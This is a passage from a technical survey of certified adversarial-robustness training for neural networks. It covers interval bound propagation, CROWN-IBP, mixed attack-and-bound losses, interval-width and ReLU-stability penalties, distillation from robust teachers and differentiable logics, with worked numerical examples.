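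Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second neural network to choose the dual variables. In this method, called predictor-verifier training, the predictor classifies the input, and the verifier takes the predictor's activations and the correct label and outputs the dual variables. Both networks train together on a weighted sum of the clean loss and a loss based on the bound. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so the verifier's mistakes only make the bound looser.

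Predictor-verifier training certified an error of at most 4.44% on MNIST and matched Wong and Kolter's result in 6 minutes instead of 5 hours. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at roughly 25 times after allowing for a faster graphics card. Learning the bound helped, but most of the benefit came from interval bounds alone. With a verifier that always output zeros, which reduces the method to plain interval bounds, the certified error bound was 5.00% on MNIST and 72.21% on CIFAR-10. The best learned verifier achieved 70.79% on CIFAR-10.

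### Warm-up, ramp-up and the weight κ

Intervals are a poor starting point for training because they widen rapidly from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron in a layer takes 100 inputs, with weights of size 0.1 and random signs. The interval's radius grows by a factor of 100 × 0.1 = 10, so three such layers multiply it by 1,000, ignoring the ReLUs. If the inputs varied independently, their effects would mostly cancel, and each layer's outputs would typically vary about as much as its inputs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide and widens them further.

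At full radius, an untrained network therefore has a huge verified loss that bears little relation to its actual robustness. Zhang and colleagues report that training on IBP alone often diverges. Developers deal with this by introducing the verified loss gradually:

- During warm-up, the network trains for a few epochs on the clean loss alone.
- During ramp-up, ε rises slowly from zero to its target. At ε = 0 every interval is a single point and the verified loss equals the clean loss.
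- Over the same period, a weight κ moves the emphasis from the clean loss to the verified loss.

The full objective is

$$\kappa \, L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \kappa) \, L_{\text{verified}}$$

Gowal and colleagues started with κ = 1 and reduced it to 1/2. Because the clean loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, the sum is no longer an upper bound on the worst case unless κ is zero, although the second term by itself still is. (Dvijotham and colleagues use κ the other way round, as the weight on the bound.)

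The final value of κ controls how much clean accuracy the developer gives up. Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with IBP at ε = 8/255 using two settings of κ. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2, the network had 51.0% clean accuracy and 27.3% certified accuracy. Fixing κ at zero raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points, to 28.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points, to 40.6%.

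Ramp-up originally took hundreds of epochs. Later work shortened it, according to Kaulen and colleagues, by adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, and by choosing starting weights and regularisers suited to IBP. Developers may also train with a slightly larger ε than the one they care about, which Gowal and colleagues found improves robustness on new images.

The intervals become much tighter during training, because lowering the verified loss favors weights that IBP can bound well. In the worked example, another network could use the hidden neurons ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) and compute the margin as 2ReLU(x₂) − 2ReLU(−x₂). This also equals 2x₂, but now IBP gives the exact minimum of 0.2. Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST at ε = 0.3. IBP alone bounded their trained network's error at 8.21%, and an exact solver with a time limit lowered the bound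 only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the bounds were 55.88% and 49.98%.

### CROWN-IBP

IBP is loosest early in training, when a better bound would help most. CROWN, a verifier based on straight-line bounds, is usually tighter but much slower. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in CROWN-IBP, which computes a bound in two passes:

1. A forward pass uses the IBP rules to find limits for every hidden neuron. These limits show which ReLUs are always on, always off or unstable.
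2. A backward pass starts from the margin. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line below it or above it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, and works back through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the input. The smallest value of such a function in the ball is easy to calculate, because each coordinate simply moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the function.

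In the worked example, both ReLUs are always on, so the backward pass gives (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ and a bound of 0.2. The verified loss falls from 0.80 to the true worst-case value of 0.60. The bound is tighter because the backward pass keeps x₁ as a symbol until the end, so the two copies cancel.

Full CROWN runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron as well as for the margins. For a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes roughly Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. CROWN-IBP runs backward passes only for the margins, so its factor is about the number of classes.

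The method then mixes the two lower bounds:

$$\underline{m} = (1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

Neither bound exceeds the true minimum, so their weighted average cannot exceed it, and the verified loss stays sound. In most settings, β falls from 1 to 0 during ramp-up, so training begins with the tighter bound and ends with plain IBP. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues instead kept β at 1 throughout and reached 54.0% certified accuracy, compared with 44.1% in the earlier IBP results.

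### Why looser bounds can train better

It seems odd to abandon the tighter bound halfway through training. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that at larger radii, training on straight-line bounds kept the weights small and seemed to leave the network with too little capacity. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, investigated the pattern systematically. They trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound at ε = 0.3, and certified each network with the bound used to train it:

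| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how much each bound can certify over a range of radii on one network with ordinary training. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly.

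hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it certifies every network that IBP certifies. The best possible result with hBox is therefore at least as good as the best with IBP. Yet hBox training did worse than IBP training, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues trace this to two properties of the loss.

The first property is continuity, which means that a tiny change in a weight should not make the bound jump. Take a single neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to train. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either zero or the ReLU's own input, using whichever leaves less area between its lower and upper lines. When w is zero or negative, it uses zero, and its bound is 1. When w is positive, it uses the input,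 and its bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises just above zero. There, following the gradient increases w, although a tiny decrease to zero would restore the bound to 1.

CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than IBP's, but not for every network. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3, then computed an upper bound on its error with each method. The bound was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN, because training had shaped the network to suit IBP's intervals and CROWN's linear bounds fitted it poorly.

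The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and followed the effect through the network. IBP and hBox bounds change along straight segments as δ varies. The other three kinds of bound in the table use the slope u/(u − l), which also depends on the weights, and later layers combine these slopes into ratios of polynomials of increasing degree. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

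The same ranking held when Jovanović and colleagues varied the starting weights, learning rate and optimiser. They also tried to fix the relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

If tighter bounds train worse because their loss surface is rough, smoothing that surface should help them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow dips. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the results did not depend on how well each training bound matched the final check. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, ordinary training gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical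 to CROWN. With smoothing, IBP fell to 87.02% and DeepPoly rose to 91.53%.

This reversal supports the explanation, but smoothed DeepPoly beat ordinary IBP by only 0.3 points. Part of IBP's drop probably comes from the smoothing method, which estimates gradients from a limited number of random trials. At larger radii, ordinary IBP remained ahead, with 25.72% against 22.19% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

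The paradox also depends on the network and the radius, and looser bounds have their clearest advantage when the radius is large. On a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, DeepPoly reached 53.16% without smoothing, compared with IBP's 45.36%, and a less computationally demanding form of smoothing raised DeepPoly to 54.91%. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' decision to keep the tighter bound at that radius.

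Zhu and colleagues kept the straight-line bounds and changed the network instead. Their method finds the worst input under the relaxed problem, runs it through the real network, and penalises the difference between the relaxed and real activations. The penalty raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

Intervals still take less computation than tighter bounds. Balauca and colleagues could not use DeepPoly on the larger networks that the leading methods use, because it required too much computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that all recent state-of-the-art certified training is based on IBP, although many of those methods now combine it with attacks. Tighter bounds are still better after training, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that they are preferred for branch-and-bound in complete verifiers.

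### What intervals cannot express

Together, the intervals for a layer's neurons form a box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the activations the layer can produce. The box doesn't capture relationships between neurons, such as two rising together or one being high only when the other is low. In the worked example, the first layer turns the square of possible inputs into a diamond. The smallest such box around the diamond has twice its area, and the combination of activations that gave IBP its margin of −0.2 lies in one of the extra corners. This enlargement is called the wrapping effect, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites research that attributes the looseness of IBP on trained networks to it.

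The restriction matters more for some kinds of perturbation. Suppose an attacker can alter an image only up to a fixed straight-line distance from the original. Using the whole allowance on one corner of the image leaves none for the others. Intervals don't preserve this constraint after the first layer, since each neuron's limits allow for the whole change falling on its own part of the image. Zhu and colleagues give such attacks on convolutional networks as a case where IBP performs poorly and convex relaxations can provide better certificates.

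In principle, a network can work around the problem by computing the same function in a form that suits intervals, as the neurons ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) did. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that the network will be small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* also cites a later result that interval certification has fundamental limits. In practice, a network of fixed size has to use some of its capacity to keep the intervals narrow. Balauca and colleagues identify this as a reason IBP training reduces clean accuracy so much.

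## Which training losses borrow from verification without being bounds?

Adversarial training keeps clean accuracy higher than IBP training does, but verifiers can prove little about the networks it produces. Many later methods therefore train on attacks and use a verifier's bounds, or simpler quantities related to them, to make the network easier to verify. Unlike the IBP loss, their training loss is not guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst-case loss.

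### Mixing an attack with a bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compare four ways of combining an attacked point, x_adv, with IBP. Each uses a weight α between 0 and 1:

- SABR runs IBP on a small box of radius αε around x_adv instead of on the whole ball. If the box would stick out of the ball, SABR first moves its centre inwards.
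- CC-IBP averages margins. For each wrong class, it takes 1 − α times the margin at x_adv plus α times the IBP bound, then computes the loss from these averages.
- MTL-IBP averages losses, giving (1 − α)L_adversarial + αL_verified.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses, so the result is L_adversarial^(1−α) × L_verified^α.

All four are expressive losses, which means that changing α can take them all the way from the attack to the bound. For a fixed network and attacked point, an expressive loss has three properties:

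1. It equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1.
2. It stays between those two values for every α in between.
3. It rises continuously as α increases.

The true worst-case loss also lies between the adversarial and verified losses, so the mixed loss may be above or below it.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how the mixed loss can end up too low. At the input (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.2, the margin is 2x₂, the worst-case loss is 0.598, and the IBP loss is 0.798. Suppose a weak attack lowers the second input only from 0.3 to 0.25, where the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. With α = 0.1, the four losses are:

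| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | Margin bound on the small box: 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 | 0.505 |
| CC-IBP | Averaged margin: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.43 | 0.501 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.798 | 0.506 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.474^0.9 × 0.798^0.1 | 0.499 |

All four values are below the worst-case loss of 0.598, so none is an upper bound on it. If the attack had found the worst point, MTL-IBP would have given 0.618, which is above the worst-case loss. Raising α to 0.4 would also have given an upper bound here, even with the weak attack. But choosing such an α reliably would require knowing the worst-case loss, which is too hard to compute.

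CROWN-IBP stays sound because it averages two lower bounds on the margin. CC-IBP replaces one of them with the margin at an attacked point, which can be well above the smallest margin in the ball.

A mixed loss can be low even when an adversarial example exists. With two classes, a verified loss below ln 2, or 0.693, proves that the network is robust. If the input is moved to (1, 0.1), the second coordinate can fall to −0.1, where the margin is −0.2 and the network gives the wrong answer. If the attack lowers that coordinate only to 0.05, the adversarial loss is 0.644. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a verified loss of 1.037. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.684, which is below ln 2 although the network is not robust.

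### Attacking from inside the network

TAPS splits the network between IBP and PGD. IBP propagates the input ball through the first layers and produces a box of possible activations. PGD then searches that box for the activations that most increase the loss after the remaining layers. The box may contain combinations of activations that no input in the ball produces, which raises the loss, and PGD may miss the worst combination, which lowers it. These errors can partly cancel, but the result may be above or below the true worst-case loss.

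If TAPS splits the two-neuron network after its ReLUs, the box includes values of h₁ as low as 0.9 and of h₂ as high as 1.1. Only the subtraction h₁ − h₂ remains, so a competent attack finds −0.2, the same value IBP gives. With several layers after the split, the search is harder and the attack can miss the worst point.

TAPS developed from COLT. At each stage of training, COLT freezes the earlier layers, encloses their possible activations in a convex region, and attacks the later layers from inside that region. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) describes COLT as effective but complicated. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, TAPS improved on COLT by connecting the gradients of the bounds with those of the attack. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

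### How much weight the bound should get

Raising α lowers clean accuracy and usually makes the network easier to verify with IBP. Certified accuracy under branch-and-bound may rise at first and then fall. In De Palma and colleagues' 2023 CIFAR-10 experiments, the best balance at ε = 8/255 was near α = 0.5 for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. At ε = 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. Branch-and-bound is more effective at small radii, so training at those radii can rely less on IBP.

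Researchers had commonly assumed that a training loss works better the more closely it approximates the worst case. De Palma and colleagues tested this for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on images held out from training. They couldn't compute the exact worst-case loss, so they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 images and used the resulting upper bound instead. They looked for the networks with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss.

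The best networks were not always those whose training loss best matched the branch-and-bound loss. Their training losses were on average above the branch-and-bound loss at ε = 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is more informative because branch-and-bound gives an upper bound, so a training loss above it is even further above the true worst case. The weight α therefore seems mainly to control how strongly training favours tight intervals, rather than to estimate the worst case accurately.

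How the two losses are combined matters more when the intervals are very wide. Suppose the adversarial loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰, and α is 0.1. MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 10⁹, which is likely to make training unstable, whereas Exp-IBP gives 10. Setting α to 10⁻⁹ would reduce the MTL-IBP loss to about 11, but the IBP term would become negligible long before the intervals were tight.

De Palma and colleagues found this difference on an 18-layer network in their study of catastrophic overfitting. The network's IBP loss before training was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks common in certified training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP could certify almost 20% of validation images after Exp-IBP training but hardly any after MTL-IBP training. The two losses behave much more alike on shallower networks designed to keep the intervals small.

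### Why a verifier can still succeed

A verifier computes new bounds from the finished weights and does not use the training loss, so a loss that was too low cannot make the certificate wrong. At worst, training produces a network that is not robust, or one that is robust but too hard to verify.

Training partly on IBP bounds helps because it narrows the network's intervals, which leaves a tighter verifier with less error to remove. In the two-neuron example at (1, 0.3), CROWN's backward pass proved robustness where IBP could not. Training therefore only has to narrow the intervals enough for a stronger verifier to prove robustness, even if the IBP bound is not positive.

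In their 2023 experiments, De Palma and colleagues first tried to prove robustness on each image with IBP and CROWN. If both failed, they tightened the bounds on unstable ReLUs and ran branch-and-bound for up to 30 minutes, searching for adversarial examples at the same time. Mixed losses thus lose less clean accuracy partly by moving computation from training to verification.

### Penalties on interval widths

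ForwAbs, from the 2024 study by De Palma and colleagues, doesn't compute a verified loss at all. It adds a penalty on a simplified version of the IBP widths to the adversarial loss. If the network has n layers with weights W¹ to Wⁿ, then

$$\bar\delta^{1} = 2\varepsilon |W^{1}|\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar\delta^{k} = |W^{k}|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}, \qquad L_{\text{ForwAbs}} = L_{\text{adversarial}} + \lambda \sum_i \bar\delta^{n}_i$$

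Here **1** is a vector of ones, the vertical bars denote absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-neuron network, every weight has absolute value 1. Each hidden neuron therefore has an interval of width 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and the margin has an interval of width 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. IBP gives the same width, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.4, because both ReLUs are on throughout the ball. When a ReLU cuts off part of an interval, IBP gives a smaller width than ForwAbs, which doesn't account for the cut.

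ForwAbs needs one extra forward pass, whereas IBP needs roughly two. The penalty restricts the weights. Choosing λ to maximise robustness at large radii substantially reduced clean accuracy.

A width limits how far the margin can move, but a certificate also depends on where the margin starts. ReLUs never increase the difference between two inputs, so every point x′ in the ball satisfies

$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\delta$$

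where δ̄ is the ForwAbs width of that margin. A developer could therefore certify an input by checking that its clean margin is more than half the width for every wrong class. At (1, 0.3) the check fails, since 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. At (1, 0.5) the clean margin is 1.0, so the check succeeds.

This check is unlikely to succeed often on deep networks, because ForwAbs widths are at least as large as IBP widths. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, IBP certified none of the test images for ForwAbs networks at ε = 8/255 or 16/255, and only 0.46% at 24/255. At 24/255, the ForwAbs penalty still raised AutoAttack accuracy to 14.39%, from 0.23% with N-FGSM training alone, which suffered catastrophic overfitting. Smaller intervals can thus help a network resist attacks even when they are still far too wide for an IBP certificate.

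SingleProp, from *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021), also needs only one extra forward pass. It keeps two numbers for each neuron, its clean value z and an estimated half-width v, and treats z − v to z + v as the neuron's range. At the output, it lowers the correct class's score by that score's half-width and raises the other scores by theirs. The penalty is the resulting increase in loss. In the two-neuron network at (1, 0.3), the shifted margin is −0.2, so the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.80 and the penalty is 0.36.

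SingleProp estimates the half-widths from the parallel-line relaxation, assuming that each clean value lies at the centre of its range. This assumption can fail at an unstable ReLU. Suppose the ReLU's input is 0 on the clean image and can vary from −1 to 1. The parallel lines give an output range from −0.5 to 1, with a half-width of 0.75. SingleProp centres this half-width on the clean output of 0 and obtains a range from −0.75 to 0.75. This range is not sound, because the real output can reach 1.

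Boopathy and colleagues report that, in their experiments, clean values differed from the centres by only about 10⁻⁷, and SingleProp trained 1.5 to 2 times as fast as IBP, with slightly lower certified accuracy. Good average agreement proves nothing about a particular input. Boopathy and colleagues also point out that even defences described as certified cannot ensure robustness at a new point until someone runs a certifier there.

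### Penalties on unstable ReLUs

Other penalties reduce the number of cases that branch-and-bound may have to consider. Twenty unstable ReLUs can create about a million combinations, but ten create only about a thousand. The lower and upper limits l and u on an unstable ReLU's input have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The ReLU-stability penalty, as De Palma and colleagues set it out in 2022, adds up

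$$\tanh(1 - l\,u)$$

over the neurons. For an unstable neuron with limits −1 and 1, the penalty is about 0.96. For a stable one with limits 1 and 3, it is about −0.96. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, which prevents one neuron from dominating the total.

IBP-R instead penalises the area of the triangle that convex verifiers use to replace an unstable ReLU:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(-l, 0)\max(u, 0)$$

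With limits of −1 and 1, the triangle's area is 0.5. Raising the lower limit to −0.1 reduces the area to 0.05, and the area becomes zero once the neuron is stable. The penalty helps even when a neuron stays unstable, because a smaller triangle gives the verifier a tighter bound before it splits anything.

IBP-R computes the limits with IBP and adds the penalty to the loss from a PGD attack. To encourage a larger safety margin, the attack searches a ball at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the developer plans to verify. One variant switches the penalty off whenever the attack succeeds, because training for an easier proof does not help on an input where the network is not robust. This variant improved clean accuracy at ε = 8/255 but had little effect at 2/255.

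Both penalties require bounds on the network's internal values at every training step, and they make the network less flexible because a stable ReLU is linear throughout the perturbation ball. IBP-R is still much simpler than COLT. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it nearly matched COLT's certified accuracy in less than a third of the training time.

Verifying the 2/255 network still took an average of 113 seconds per image, and the verifier failed to reach an answer on 5.7% of images. With an older rule for choosing which ReLU to split, it failed on 11.7%. The training penalty can make robustness easier to prove, but the proof still depends on the verifier.

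Neuron-behaviour-consistency penalties encourage stability by penalising neurons that behave differently at the clean input and at a nearby perturbed input in the ball. This avoids computing bounds, but it adds forward passes and checks only the points compared. A neuron that is on at both points may still switch off elsewhere in the ball. Proving it stable requires sound bounds on its input over the whole ball.

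Even perfect stability does not establish robustness. Both ReLUs in the two-neuron network are on throughout the ball around (1, 0.1), so the IBP-R area is zero, but the ball contains an adversarial example. Stability makes verification easy here because the verifier has no ReLUs to split, but it still has to compute the margin, and it finds a counterexample.

### Penalties on curvature and slope

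Local-linearity penalties make the loss closer to linear within the ball. GradAlign compares the input gradient at a clean image with the gradient at a random nearby point and penalises any difference in direction. ELLE takes two random points in the ball and a third point between them, and penalises any difference between the loss at the third point and the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the other two.

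GradAlign requires differentiating through a gradient during training, which adds considerable computation. ELLE avoids this by evaluating the loss at extra points. Either penalty can help prevent catastrophic overfitting. More linear networks may also be easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues (2024) found lower IBP losses after multi-step PGD training, which tends to produce more locally linear networks than one-step training.

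A perfectly linear network can still give the wrong answer. Around (1, 0.1), the two-neuron network's margin is exactly 2x₂, so the loss gradient points in the same direction throughout the ball. The GradAlign penalty is zero, despite the adversarial example. To turn linearity into a certificate, one needs a proven limit γ on how far the margin departs from its straight-line approximation anywhere in the ball. Then

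$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \varepsilon \lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_1 - \gamma$$

The middle term is the largest drop that the straight line allows. In the two-neuron network, γ is zero and the gradient's norm is 2. The formula gives −0.2 at (1, 0.1) and 0.2 at (1, 0.3), so it certifies only the second input. GradAlign and ELLE compare a few random points, which cannot establish γ.

Jacobian penalties instead train the network to have small slopes at each training example. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every class score with respect to every input coordinate. Penalizing it requires extra gradient computations, and too strong a penalty makes the network insensitive to useful differences between images.

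A small slope at one point also does not rule out a steep slope nearby. Suppose the margin is 1 − 20ReLU(x − 0.1), the clean input is 0, and ε = 0.2. The slope at 0 is zero, but the margin at 0.2 is −1. A certificate would need a sound bound on the slope throughout the ball, such as the one Raghunathan and colleagues computed with a semidefinite program.

Lipschitz penalties try to limit the slope everywhere. A Lipschitz constant K for the margin means that changing every input coordinate by at most ε cannot change the margin by more than Kε. If K is a proven limit, then

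$$m(x') \ge m(x) - K\varepsilon$$

The network is robust throughout the ball if the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class.

Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change gives a simple, sound value for K. In the two-neuron network, the first layer and the final subtraction can each double the largest change, so K = 4. The bound at (1, 0.3) is then 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.2, and the check fails. The smallest sound value of K is 2, which gives a bound of 0.2 and proves robustness. Multiplying the factors is quick, but it assumes that all layers can reach their worst case at the same time.

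A penalty that estimates K from sampled points is weaker still. It can improve training, but the slope may be steeper between the samples, so the estimate cannot be used as the K in a certificate. Lowering a global K also restricts the network everywhere, including far from the data. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that Lipschitz regularisation is particularly effective when straight-line distance defines the ball. Some networks have a Lipschitz limit built into their layers, so they don't rely on a penalty to keep K low.

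### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher to recover some of the clean accuracy that certified training loses. In both, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and stays fixed while the student learns.

CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the networks' features, meaning their activations just before the last layer. For each feature, it averages the student's activation at x_adv with the lower and upper IBP limits, using the same α as CC-IBP. This gives a small interval with ends aᵢ and bᵢ. If tᵢ is the teacher's activation on the clean image, CC-Dist adds the following penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the CC-IBP loss:

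$$\sum_i \max\{(a_i - t_i)^2,\,(b_i - t_i)^2\}$$

The penalty is small only if both ends are close to the teacher's value. At α = 1, the penalty is an upper bound on how far the student's features can be from the teacher's anywhere in the ball. At smaller α, it has the same weakness as other mixed losses.

AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares class probabilities instead. If p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, its loss is

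$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha L_{\text{verified}}$$

The first term, a KL divergence, trains the student to give the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. With two classes, an ordinary adversarial loss always falls as the margin grows, but the KL term is smallest when the student is as confident as the teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 80%, that happens at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39.

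The KL term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the same student gives the correct class a probability of 99% even at the worst point in the ball. The worst-case loss is 0.01, but the KL term is 0.43 because the student is more confident than the teacher. AD-CERT is therefore not an expressive loss in the strict sense, although α plays much the same role.

Teachers are useful here even though verifiers can prove little about them. The CC-Dist paper compares teachers with their students, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images:

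| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

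TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy appears slightly higher than its AutoAttack accuracy only because the two were measured on different sets of images.

The AD-CERT paper describes its own teachers as having roughly zero certified accuracy, including on TinyImageNet, but its evidence is weak. The paper tried to verify only ten images for each teacher and verified none. If the images were chosen at random, a network with a certified accuracy of 17.4% would fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

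Distillation gave modest but fairly consistent gains. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised the clean accuracy of CC-IBP from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Similar penalties for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points on this benchmark and TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points, although only MTL-IBP's gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-Dist improved clean accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

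The student has to train on attacked images to learn the teacher's robustness. In an AD-CERT experiment without IBP, a student trained to match the teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 89.89% clean accuracy, slightly above the teacher's. Its AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Training the student to match its outputs on attacked images to the teacher's outputs on clean images raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 73.62%.

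The developer has to train two networks, run the teacher on every batch, and verify the student to get any certificate. It is less clear which distillation loss works better. In a direct comparison at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images and CC-Dist certified 59.80%, though CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy. But CC-Dist certified an average of 64.43% in its original experiments. The AD-CERT paper identifies the teacher as the main remaining difference between the two set-ups, so CC-Dist may depend more on having a suitable teacher.

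## Can a written requirement be turned into a loss?

The losses described so far mostly target one requirement, that the network should give the correct class throughout a ball. Developers often have other requirements. A classifier that reads photographs of dice should never report two opposite faces at once, and a network that steers a car should keep it on the road. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) says the biggest obstacle to verifying such requirements is that most networks do not learn them from the training data.

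Property-driven training therefore writes the requirement as a logical formula φ and translates it into a logical loss, a number that grows with the size of the violation. Training minimises a weighted sum of this number and the usual prediction loss:

$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,L_\varphi$$

In their 2021 study, Casadio and colleagues fixed the weights α at 1 and β at 0.2. A fixed weight can favour one translation just because its losses are larger. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, avoided this by adjusting the weight during training to keep the logical term's gradient half as long as the prediction loss's.

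### Translating a formula

A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a formula into a loss for gradient training. The rules replace each logical word with arithmetic, and the arithmetic differs between logics. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare seven of these logics in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*.

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures violation from zero upwards, with zero meaning true:

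- "r is at most s" becomes max(r − s, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two violations.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero as soon as either part is true.

DL2 has no separate rule for "implies", so Flinkow and colleagues use the rule for "at most", which requires the premise to score no higher than the conclusion.

Fuzzy logics are much older and measure truth from 0 to 1. In Gödel logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. "A implies B" is fully true if A is no truer than B, and otherwise it is as true as B. Training can minimise 1 minus the truth value of the requirement.

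Suppose a classifier gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for "dog", "mammal" and "animal", and the requirement is

$$\text{dog} \Rightarrow (\text{mammal} \wedge \text{animal})$$

On some picture the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. For DL2, the formula splits into "dog implies mammal" and "dog implies animal", with violations of 0.3 and 0.6, so the loss is 0.9. In Gödel logic, the conclusion has a truth value of 0.3, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.3. The premise is truer than that, so the whole formula is also worth 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. The two losses react differently to a small rise in each score:

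| | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Slope for "dog" | +2 | 0 |
| Slope for "mammal" | −1 | 0 |
| Slope for "animal" | −1 | −1 |

Under Gödel logic, a training step raises only the "animal" score. The "mammal" score is also too low, but it doesn't affect the loss until the "animal" score reaches the same level. Training with DL2 raises both scores at once. It also lowers the "dog" score, because an implication holds whenever its premise is false. Without the prediction loss, the network could meet the requirement by no longer recognising dogs.

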